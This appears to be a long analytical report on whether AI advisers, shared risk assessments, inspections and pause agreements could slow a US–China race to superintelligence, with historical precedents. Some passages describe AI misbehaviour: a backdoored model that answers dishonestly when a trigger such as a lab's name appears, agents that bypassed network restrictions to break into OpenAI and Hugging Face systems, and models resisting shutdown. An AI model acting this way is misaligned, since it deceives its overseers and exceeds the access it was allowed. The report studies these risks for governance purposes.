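In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, but in a stag hunt, each side does better by holding back if the other does too. Carlsmith uses an example to show that a race to build superintelligence could be a stag hunt. One country thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60 per cent chance if its rival does, and a 10 per cent chance if neither rushes.

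The best choice also depends on how much the country values each outcome. Suppose it values a world order it leads at 1, one its rival leads at 0.4, a mixture of the two at 0.7 and extinction at 0. If it rushes alone, it has a 50 per cent chance of leading the world, which is worth 0.50 on average. If both rush, each wins half the time. The table shows what each combination is worth to the country.

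| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the country is sure its rival will hold back, it should hold back too, because 0.63 is more than 0.50. If it is sure its rival will rush, it should also rush, because 0.33 is more than 0.16. If it is unsure, it should hold back when

*p* × 0.63 + (1 − *p*) × 0.16 > *p* × 0.50 + (1 − *p*) × 0.33

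where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back. This is true when *p* is above about 57 per cent.

If the risk of building first is only 20 per cent and the other figures stay the same, rushing alone is worth 0.80, against 0.63 for joint restraint. The country then does better by rushing, even if it is certain that its rival won't. If the rival sees the race the same way, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which both rush and each can expect only 0.48. With the other figures fixed, joint restraint can last without enforcement only if the risk of building first is above 37 per cent.

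Each country may also believe that it is the more careful of the two, and so think the risk is 50 per cent if it builds first and 60 per cent if the other does. They can't both be right, and if a shared assessment convinced them that the risk was 55 per cent whoever built first, each would need to be only 43 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

Carlsmith adds that two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. If the risk were 80 per cent when both rush, joining the race would be worth about 0.14, less than the 0.16 from staying out. Each country would then do better to hold back, whatever it expects its rival to do.

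### Why private warnings aren't enough

Suppose two governments used to think the risk of building first was 20 per cent. Each then receives a secret assessment that puts it at 50 per cent, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other still believes the old figure. A government that believes the old figure will rush regardless, so the chance that the other will hold back is at most 50 per cent. That is below the 57 per cent needed to make holding back worthwhile, so both governments rush. Both would prefer a joint slowdown, but neither knows the other would too.

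It may not help if only one government learns that the other has also seen the danger. Suppose the first learns this from a spy. The second doesn't know about the spy and still doubts that the first has seen the danger, so it expects the first to rush and plans to rush as well. The first can work this out and should therefore rush too.

Common knowledge removes these doubts because each government also knows what the other knows. The simplest way to create it is to present the assessment to both governments in the same room, where each can see the other hearing it. They don't need to be certain. In this example, it would be enough for each informed government to be 60 per cent sure that the other was informed and to expect an informed rival to hold back.

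Goldhaber hopes AI advisers could create common knowledge on a much larger scale. If nearly everyone had a good adviser, each person could infer that most others were getting similar advice. This might start a "preference cascade", in which people speak up because they realise others agree. Governments with good advisers could likewise expect their rivals to understand the danger.

Goldhaber says that shared access to excellent advice would turn an adversarial game into a cooperative one. That is true only if the danger is great enough, because advice changes what people believe about the race but not what they would gain by winning it. If building first carried a 20 per cent risk, common knowledge of that risk would make each government certain that the other would rush.

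Common knowledge of the risk doesn't guarantee restraint, even when the risk is 50 per cent. A government that expects its rival to rush should still rush, so each will hold back only if it expects the other to. Carlsmith thinks credible signs of willingness to cooperate make that expectation more likely. For example, a government could publicly delay one large training run and invite its rival to do the same.

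### Four ways to share an assessment

Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American company's AI model if it advised China to slow down, and American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese one. Two governments could try to overcome this distrust in at least four ways.

| Method | Why both sides might trust it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each side runs its own model on evidence they have agreed on | Neither has to trust the other's software | If the answers differ, each can blame the other's model |
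| Both inspect and run one open model | Each can repeat every result on its own computers | Its developer may have tampered with it |
| A neutral body runs a model | It may be able to see secrets that neither side would show the other | One side may doubt that it is neutral or competent |
| Models from several developers answer the same questions | They are unlikely all to favour the same country | They may share mistakes because they learned from similar data |

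Governments could combine these methods. They might agree on a set of test results and incident reports, then have each side's own model and one open model estimate the risk of a planned training run. If they exchanged sealed estimates on the same day, neither could adjust its estimate after seeing the other's. Agreeing in advance on how much risk is too much would also help, because a limit is easier to accept before anyone knows whose project it will stop.

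Carlsmith thinks restraint should work more like a series of decisions than a single long pause. At each step, the rivals would decide whether the next level of capability is safe enough to develop, and they would need a new assessment each time. They might also have to change their safety standard if projects outside the agreement were catching up.

Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong track records could bring rivals' expectations closer together. But both sides would have to believe that the forecasters' skill extends to unprecedented dangers.

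### Tampering, secrets and bluffing

A developer could train a model to answer honestly except when a question contains a trigger, such as the name of a particular laboratory. Rivals might not discover this even with access to the whole model, because it consists of billions of numbers whose meaning people can't simply read. Random testing could easily miss the trigger too. If one question in a million contained it, 10,000 random questions would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it.

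Inspectors would do better to focus on the questions that matter, vary the names and other details in them, and compare the answers with those of a model from a different developer. They would also need to confirm that the model giving the advice was the one they had inspected, which they could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the models' files.

Secrecy is another obstacle, since some of the best evidence of danger comes from unreleased models, which even allies can find hard to share. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) relays news that the US government had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, and had then dropped the request.

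Forethought suggests that AI negotiators could process both sides' private information in complete confidence. A sealed computer might do the same for a risk assessment by reading both countries' test results, giving a single estimate and erasing everything else. But if the estimate rose from 10 to 40 per cent when one country added its data, the other could infer that its rival had built something powerful, and such news can speed up a race. The computer would reveal less if it reported only whether the risk was above an agreed limit. Such facilities still need work, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure infrastructure for evaluating AI among its priorities.

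Two governments can also accept the same estimate but want different things. Suppose one of them values a mixed world order at 0.5 instead of 0.7. Joint restraint is then worth only 0.45 to it, less than the 0.50 it would get by rushing alone, so it would rush even though it agreed with every probability in the assessment. Better information wouldn't change its choice, but its rival might by offering it a larger share of AI's benefits. If that offer made it value the mixed order at more than about 0.56, it would prefer joint restraint.

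Finally, each side has a reason to exaggerate the danger. In the original example, a country is better off if its rival holds back, whether the country plans to hold back (0.63 instead of 0.16) or rush (0.50 instead of 0.33). A government that secretly planned to rush would therefore have reason to sound as worried as a sincere one and make the same promises.

One government could also distort a shared assessment by choosing which evidence to submit. For instance, it might submit every test in which a model resisted shutdown and leave out those in which the same model behaved well. The two governments could make this harder by agreeing on the tests in advance and requiring each other to submit all the results.

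### What Aumann's theorem promises

Even honest advisers may start with different evidence. By Aumann's theorem, their estimates must still match once those estimates are common knowledge, provided the advisers are perfectly rational and have the same prior probabilities.

To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that one adviser put the risk at 30 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. The first adviser's estimate would be 30 per cent in every situation consistent with this common knowledge, so the average risk across those situations must be 30 per cent. The second adviser's estimate would be 50 per cent in every one of them, so the average must also be 50 per cent. This is a contradiction, because the advisers share the same prior probabilities and so must get the same average.

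The estimate that rivals agree on under the theorem may not reflect all the evidence they hold between them. Suppose two governments each run a different test on the same model, and each test is equally likely to come out positive or negative. The model is hiding its real behaviour if the two results differ, and isn't if they match. Neither government can learn anything about this from its own result, so both put the chance at 50 per cent, and each knows that the other does. They would know the answer for certain if they exchanged results, so rivals need to share their evidence as well as their conclusions.

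The theorem also doesn't imply that people who start with different beliefs, or priors, will agree. The worried and sceptical participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, for example, still disagreed after eight weeks of discussion. If they knew each other's estimates as well as the theorem requires, they must have had different priors or reasoned imperfectly. Two AI models from different developers could disagree for the same reasons. Copies of one open model would come closer to having the same prior, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right, because they would also make the same mistakes.

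### The international scientific panels

Governments already have access to shared assessments by human experts, such as the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to the report's Office of the Chair. About 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February. Its advisory panel includes China but not the United States, which commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the report does not endorse any policy.

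In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members include two from the United States and two from China. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN doesn't review their findings, according to the panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, Newsday reported. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records that the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish their procedures.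 Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee's links with Russian institutions. A neutral body that ran an AI model would probably face similar doubts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a Preliminary Report in July, based on broad consensus among its members. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to make decisions but may get it too late to act. It also finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI, which is a serious gap if fear of a rival's military power drives the race. It announced that it expects to publish its first full report in 2027.

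In September the panel released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on a recent accident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel relied on what the two companies disclosed, an investigation by the research organisation METR, and wider research. The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

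Critics soon disputed both the brief and the panel's independence. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the panel had presented a company's poor oversight as a technical problem with the model. They also called the panel's structure opaque. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

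Both bodies can present the same findings to many governments at once, which is a good way to create common knowledge. But because the American government backs neither of them, Chinese officials can't tell from these reports what American leaders believe. The UN brief also states that there is no reliable estimate of the most extreme outcomes, whereas in the worked example a government needs to know whether the risk is above 37 per cent. An AI adviser could provide a number, but it would have to earn more trust than a panel with members from dozens of countries has earned so far.

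### Checking what rivals do

Suppose both governments accept that the risk of building first is 50 per cent, and this is common knowledge. Each still needs to be at least 57 per cent sure that the other will hold back. Inspections can supply some of that confidence. If a government thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of keeping its word, and inspectors would find and stop 30 per cent of secret projects, the chance that the rival is held back rises to 58 per cent, just above the 57 per cent needed.

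If the risk is 20 per cent, inspectors have a harder job, because each side would gain by cheating even if it trusted the other completely. A country that cheats undetected gets 0.80. If inspectors catch the cheating early enough for the rival to start racing too, the cheater gets 0.48. Inspectors must therefore catch cheating more than 53 per cent of the time to make its average value lower than the 0.63 from joint restraint. Good inspections could preserve restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where agreement about the risk would not be enough.

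Carlsmith is more hopeful about restraint among companies in one country, because their government can set rules and enforce them. Countries have no such authority above them, but they could check one another's use of computing power. Large training runs need many advanced chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. According to estimates in the UN panel's Preliminary Report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, so inspections in those two countries would cover most of that computing power.

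Inspectors would find it much harder to monitor research on algorithms, and better algorithms could let a secret project manage with fewer chips. A country might also leave the agreement after a change of leaders. Carlsmith mentions that rivals could agree to build data centres that are easy to attack, so that each could stop the other if cooperation broke down.

AI systems might also make inspections more acceptable. Forethought suggests using them as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector's findings, as they would a shared risk assessment. But it is much easier to check whether a data centre is using more chips than an agreement allows than to check whether superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. For example, human inspectors could compare the AI inspector's findings with the data centre's electricity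 use. Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in 1958 to work on a similarly practical problem, how to detect nuclear tests.

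## Who has to be persuaded, and do they act on what they learn?

AI advisers could slow AI development by convincing leaders directly or by convincing the public, who could then pressure leaders. Experiments show that AI systems can change people's minds, but the methods that make them more persuasive tend to make them less accurate. Leaders received many warnings in 2026, and accidents and demonstrations seemed to influence them more than forecasts did. Even those who wanted to slow down mostly waited for others to go first, so some researchers want governments to agree in advance on what would make them pause.

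### Two routes to a slowdown

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines one future in which everyone has a trusted AI adviser that puts truth ahead of flattery. The advisers point out that most people would lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. This sets off a preference cascade in which a large majority says openly that it wants the race to stop. Goldhaber expects this to carry more weight than any poll or petition.

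Such a cascade can start because people often hide an opinion until they see others express it, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. Suppose 100 researchers at an AI company all privately want to slow down. One will say so regardless, a second will if one colleague has, a third will if two have, and so on, so eventually all 100 speak. But if the second researcher needs to see two colleagues speak first, the first speaks alone and nobody follows. Trusted advisers could help by telling each researcher how many others agree before anyone has to take a risk.

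In Goldhaber's other scenario, every government consults AI advisers, some of them tools for intelligence analysts and others thoroughly tested agents. The advisers explain to leaders how the race stands and where each possible move would lead. They also recommend chips and institutions that would let countries check one another's promises. Leaders then make fewer dangerous mistakes and reach lasting agreements.

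| | Persuading the public | Persuading leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Opinion can shift suddenly, but laws usually take years | A few people can act within days |
| Access to secrets | Advisers see only what companies and governments publish | Advisers may see unreleased models and intelligence reports |
| Legitimacy | Strong, if most people agree | Weak, if the evidence and the rules are secret |
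| Manipulation | Campaigns can reach millions of people | Lobbyists and spies need to mislead only a few |
| Control of the adviser | Mostly the companies that sell it | Officials, and the companies that supply them |

Goldhaber doesn't explain how public opinion would halt the race. Voters could elect new leaders and staff could refuse to work, but the Chinese government doesn't face competitive elections. Laws are also slow to take effect. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years, because after Congress passes a law, an agency still needs money, staff and a long consultation. If that's right, it would take longer than some researchers expect to have before superintelligence arrives.

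Leaders can act faster and see more, but the public has to trust them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the White House and the main AI companies had agreed on a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about its secrecy. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the framework. If officials followed an AI adviser's advice to delay a model under secret rules like these, outsiders couldn't tell whether the danger was real or the government was favouring a competitor.

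Whoever controls the advisers could influence both groups. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that once AI systems do most research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. It will then be harder to get people to trust the right ones. Forethought worries that a biased or mediocre tool could win trust early and keep it by recommending itself over its rivals. Goldhaber likewise expects many groups to falsely claim to be building truthful AI. As one remedy, Forethought suggests that organisations with less money but better incentives test the tools and publish the results, which would be cheaper than building their own.

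### Can AI advisers change the public's mind?

In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, published in Science in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, then checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions, up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person mattered less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

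In the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in Nature that chatbots could change how people felt about candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. Likely Trump voters who talked to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, a small change but larger than political advertisements usually produce.

These experiments tested whether AI could move people towards a view the researchers had chosen. Goldhaber's scenario depends on AI moving people towards the truth, and the evidence for that is mixed. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans talk to an AI model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But the same year, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues found that an AI model's verdicts on news headlines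 didn't make people better overall at telling true ones from false ones. The model identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but when it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less.

Today's models are much stronger, but people can still reach the wrong answer. In the 2026 debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, individual judges were wrong 42 per cent of the time even after hearing two AI systems argue both sides.

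AI can also help groups find out what they agree on. In a 2024 study with 5,734 people in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had an AI system read each group member's opinion on a political question and write a statement that the whole group might support. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A mediator like this could help citizens agree on how much risk to accept, but they would have to find out how large the risk was some other way.

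People in experiments have to listen to the AI, but outside the laboratory they can ignore it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that clever people, including some who build or invest in AI models, post false opinions online every day that they could correct by briefly asking one of those models. It also gives some reasons for hope. People may find a precise probability more natural from a machine than from a person, and a well-known AI forecaster could earn a reputation that anyone can look up. A series of accurate forecasts in the late 2020s and early 2030s might gradually teach people to rely on AI judgement, though that could be too late if superintelligence arrives around 2030.

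### Do people need persuading?

Many Americans already say they would accept slower AI development. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent prioritised speed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Both surveys came before the alarming events of 2026.

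People give nothing up by agreeing with a survey question, and they may feel differently when a slowdown threatens their savings. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on the story investors tell about AI. A worker who wants slower AI may also have a pension that falls in value when an AI company announces a delay.

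Most voters also care more about other things. A senator whose voters favour a slowdown by eight to one can safely ignore that preference if they vote on rents and hospital bills. AI advisers could therefore have more effect by showing people how AI will change their own lives than by arguing for a slowdown that most of them already favour.

### What institutions do with forecasts

Governments had good human forecasters long before AI could match them. From 2011 to 2015 the research agency of the US intelligence services ran forecasting tournaments, which a team led by Philip Tetlock won. The intelligence services also ran a secret prediction market for their own analysts from 2010 to 2020. Britain opened a similar platform for officials, called Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Alexander says that Google DeepMind had superforecasters predict the risks from one of its models, but that only a few institutions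 use them, and only for a few very important questions.

Cost is one reason organisations don't use forecasts, and AI is removing it, but office politics could still discourage their use. Scored forecasts show who was wrong, so an official with a high reputation has more to lose from them than a junior analyst does. Written forecasts could also create legal risk. If a company releases a model that was forecast to have a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and the disaster happens, the forecast could be used as evidence in court, so the company's lawyers might prefer that nobody request one.

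Senior officials sometimes read AI forecasts. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the race to superintelligence goes badly. But demonstrations of what AI could already do seem to have had more effect on policy. Anthropic's April announcement about Claude Mythos, for instance, pushed the Trump administration into deciding which models companies could release.

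*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials used that power several times over the next few months. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials concluded that its abilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. So a government can act quickly on technical evidence, but these measures limited who could use finished models and didn't stop the companies from building stronger ones.

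### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Teams decide how to spend their research budget and choose up to two other actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival. They may keep some choices secret. A facilitator then announces what happened. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

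In at least 10 sessions, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to. Players acting as AI companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was. But no team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI chose to delay because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every session.

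Few sessions produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would keep its promise, and usually at least one party with a lot of AI research capacity broke it. This could happen even if most players were trustworthy. If each of four parties keeps its word 80 per cent of the time, at least one will break the agreement 59 per cent of the time.

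The sessions went best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict inspections. Agreements made in a hurry at the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Early action on safety didn't always last, because teams sometimes moved on to other goals once they had dealt with the first alarm. In the United States, elections often distracted the government or brought in a president who abandoned an agreement. AI became the deciding issue in a presidential election in only a few sessions, near the end.

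The design of the game explains some of this. Teams had conditions for winning. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, and made companies pull ahead of governments that didn't plan. Three of the authors designed the game, ran the sessions and summarised their own impressions, and facilitators had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Players may also take risks that a real president wouldn't, because a game has no real consequences. The players had no AI advisers, but many of them understood the danger, and their behaviour suggests that having an adviser explain it again would have changed little. Advisers that helped players negotiate in the early turns might have been more useful.

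### Leaders who warn and keep building

The staff of AI companies faced a similar conflict in July 2026. More than 1,200 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement warned that AI capabilities might grow beyond people's ability to understand or control them, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, rather than to pause now.

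*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi, relays an early count in which about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. The signatories included many senior people, and some who hadn't signed may have been busy or cautious. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, a signatory, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder. He also warned that a coordinated slowdown could run into competition law, which restricts agreements between rival companies.

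If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would probably benefit, but the companies' refusal to do so makes their warnings easier to dismiss. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that quickly followed the industry's request. Critics accused the companies of showing off their virtue, or of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. They also pointed out that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. People who distrust the companies may also distrust an AI adviser built by one of them, even when the adviser is right.

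A real accident had already produced some restraint. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the statement. Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company shut down the unreleased model involved. OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals, though neither Altman's remarks nor the company's statement suggests that it meant to give up its competitive position. An accident can persuade people who doubt a forecast, because it has already happened. But waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about a danger if the first serious one might be an AI takeover.

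### A plan, a bill and an accord

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July, is a detailed plan for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Even with the delay, AI would change life very quickly. According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Voters who want a slowdown because they fear for their jobs might not consider this plan a slowdown.

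The plan would reach both the public and leaders. Governments would agree to slow down and check on one another, while AI companies would be open about everything except their finished models so that outsiders could assess the risks. One commenter argued for restricting the exchange of research ideas too, because a better algorithm could let a small laboratory build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, replied that this would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. More secrecy might slow research, but it would also give the public's advisers less information.

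Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even if "your audience is probably not going to listen". After "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a few weeks later, he became much more hopeful that people would choose a careful path. Scher and colleagues, who propose a stricter halt, wrote in July that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Politicians proposed different measures. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and by November Casar was calling a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Also in September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) urging AI companies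 to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately instead of waiting for federal action.

The White House chose oversight instead. In the September accord, six companies made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also supported building data centres rapidly, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies were to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

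The accord shows that warnings can lead to action without leading to a slowdown. An official who accepts that AI is dangerous can still favor more inspection instead, particularly if they also expect AI to bring growth and military strength. Good auditors might still make a later slowdown easier by giving governments evidence that doesn't come only from the companies.

### Deciding before the evidence arrives

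One way to turn beliefs into action is to agree in advance on what evidence would trigger a pause. OpenAI has already promised in its safety policy that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company will pause development until it has better controls. Such a promise is weak if the company that made it also decides when it applies. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the models in the July break-in might have reached the critical level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had.

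In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes that countries first define a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Tests of AI ability and figures on AI investment and the economy would help to identify when AI had crossed it, but a panel of leading experts would make the final decision. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once the panel declared the threshold crossed.

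During that month the United States would hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause and didn't try to steal American models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development and on other problems that might arrive about the same time, such as new weapons, ownership of resources in space and rights of digital minds. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, because he doubts it would accept the plan otherwise.

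The threshold has to come before AI can take over or any country is far stronger than the rest, but late enough that leaders can see what is about to happen and delegates can get good help from AI. AI advisers could compare hundreds of draft clauses overnight, simulate how a treaty might fail, or look for terms that every side would accept. A short pause could also delay a lot of progress. If AI had made research ten times faster, a one-month pause would delay as much progress as used to take ten months.

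MacAskill thinks a one-month pause is short enough for the United States to keep its lead, and that delegates could extend it if they needed longer. A defined threshold would also turn a gradual change into a clear event that politicians and the public could prepare for. MacAskill suggests that AI researchers could enforce the pause themselves by forming a union whose members agree in advance to stop work unless the United States keeps to the plan.

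The plan could still fail. If AI went from the threshold to superintelligence in a few weeks, the delegates might arrive too late. If the leading American company were only three weeks ahead, it could lose its lead during a month's pause that China didn't join. The experts on the panel might also disagree, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did after eight weeks of discussion. Companies could also put off the tests that would show they had crossed the threshold.

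A commenter on the proposal worried that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion when none was happening, or that everyone would wait for one that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress. The commenter also pointed out that most world leaders don't expect an intelligence explosion. Some might promise more than they otherwise would because they think they will never have to follow through. That could make the agreement easier to sign now, but those leaders would have the strongest reason to break it if the panel declared that an explosion had begun.

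## When has expert analysis led scientists or states to hold back?

Scientists and governments have sometimes held back a technology after experts analysed its dangers. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 and have held back from making mirror life since 2024. Governments gave up biological weapons, moved nuclear tests underground and phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In most of these cases, people gave up little or had another way to get most of what they wanted. Advanced AI is worth far more to the companies and states building it than what was given up in those cases.

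### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined bacterial genes to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer in animals. Robert Pollack, a biologist at another laboratory, worried that the virus's genes might get into *E. coli* and harm laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off on copying the DNA in bacteria because he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe.

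The techniques soon became much easier to use. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of this research, to set up an advisory committee.

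Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end it. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Researchers needed only laboratory coats and ordinary hygiene for the safest experiments, but airlocks, showers and specially weakened bacteria for the riskiest. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, still had to wait.

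The conference also recognised that many of the hazards might prove smaller than scientists suspected, which turned out to be the case. The NIH issued strict rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995) that scientists had since done millions of experiments without incident and that most were no longer regulated. They accepted that the people who had seen no risk at all had been right.

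That doesn't make the pause a mistake, because nobody had good evidence either way in 1974. In a foreword to Donald Fredrickson's memoirs, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimated that the conference and the rules delayed the research by two or three years at most, and he thought the caution was reasonable. But Fredrickson, who ran the NIH at the time, complained that the rules had made it harder to find out how large the risks were. A pause in AI development could have the same drawback if researchers need to study a more powerful model to learn whether it is safe.

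The scientists had several reasons to comply besides the letter's arguments. The warning came from leaders in the field who were also delaying their own work. Researchers who broke the later rules could lose their funding, as Martin Cline of the University of California did after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients in 1980. Many scientists also feared that Congress would write stricter rules if scientists didn't write their own.

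Few companies had much to lose from the moratorium. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that a similar conference could settle later disputes involving strong economic interests or deep ethical disagreements.

It is also unclear whether biologists would have accepted a much longer halt. In *The Asilomar Conference*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) argues that their success in delaying a few experiments is little evidence of what they would have done if the danger had looked far worse, because stopping the whole field would have been a vast sacrifice. Many of them also believed that nobody should restrict science. The precautions might not have been enough if the danger had been real, since the weakened bacteria proved hardier than scientists had thought.

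### Mirror life

In December 2024, biologists warned about mirror bacteria at least ten years before anyone could build one. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

The warning appeared in Science with 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates. Two of the 38 summarised it in Think Global Health. They expected that scientists could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might evade them and cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants. Viruses and amoebae, which keep ordinary bacteria in check, might not be able to attack them either. The bacteria could then spread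 irreversibly, like an invasive species.

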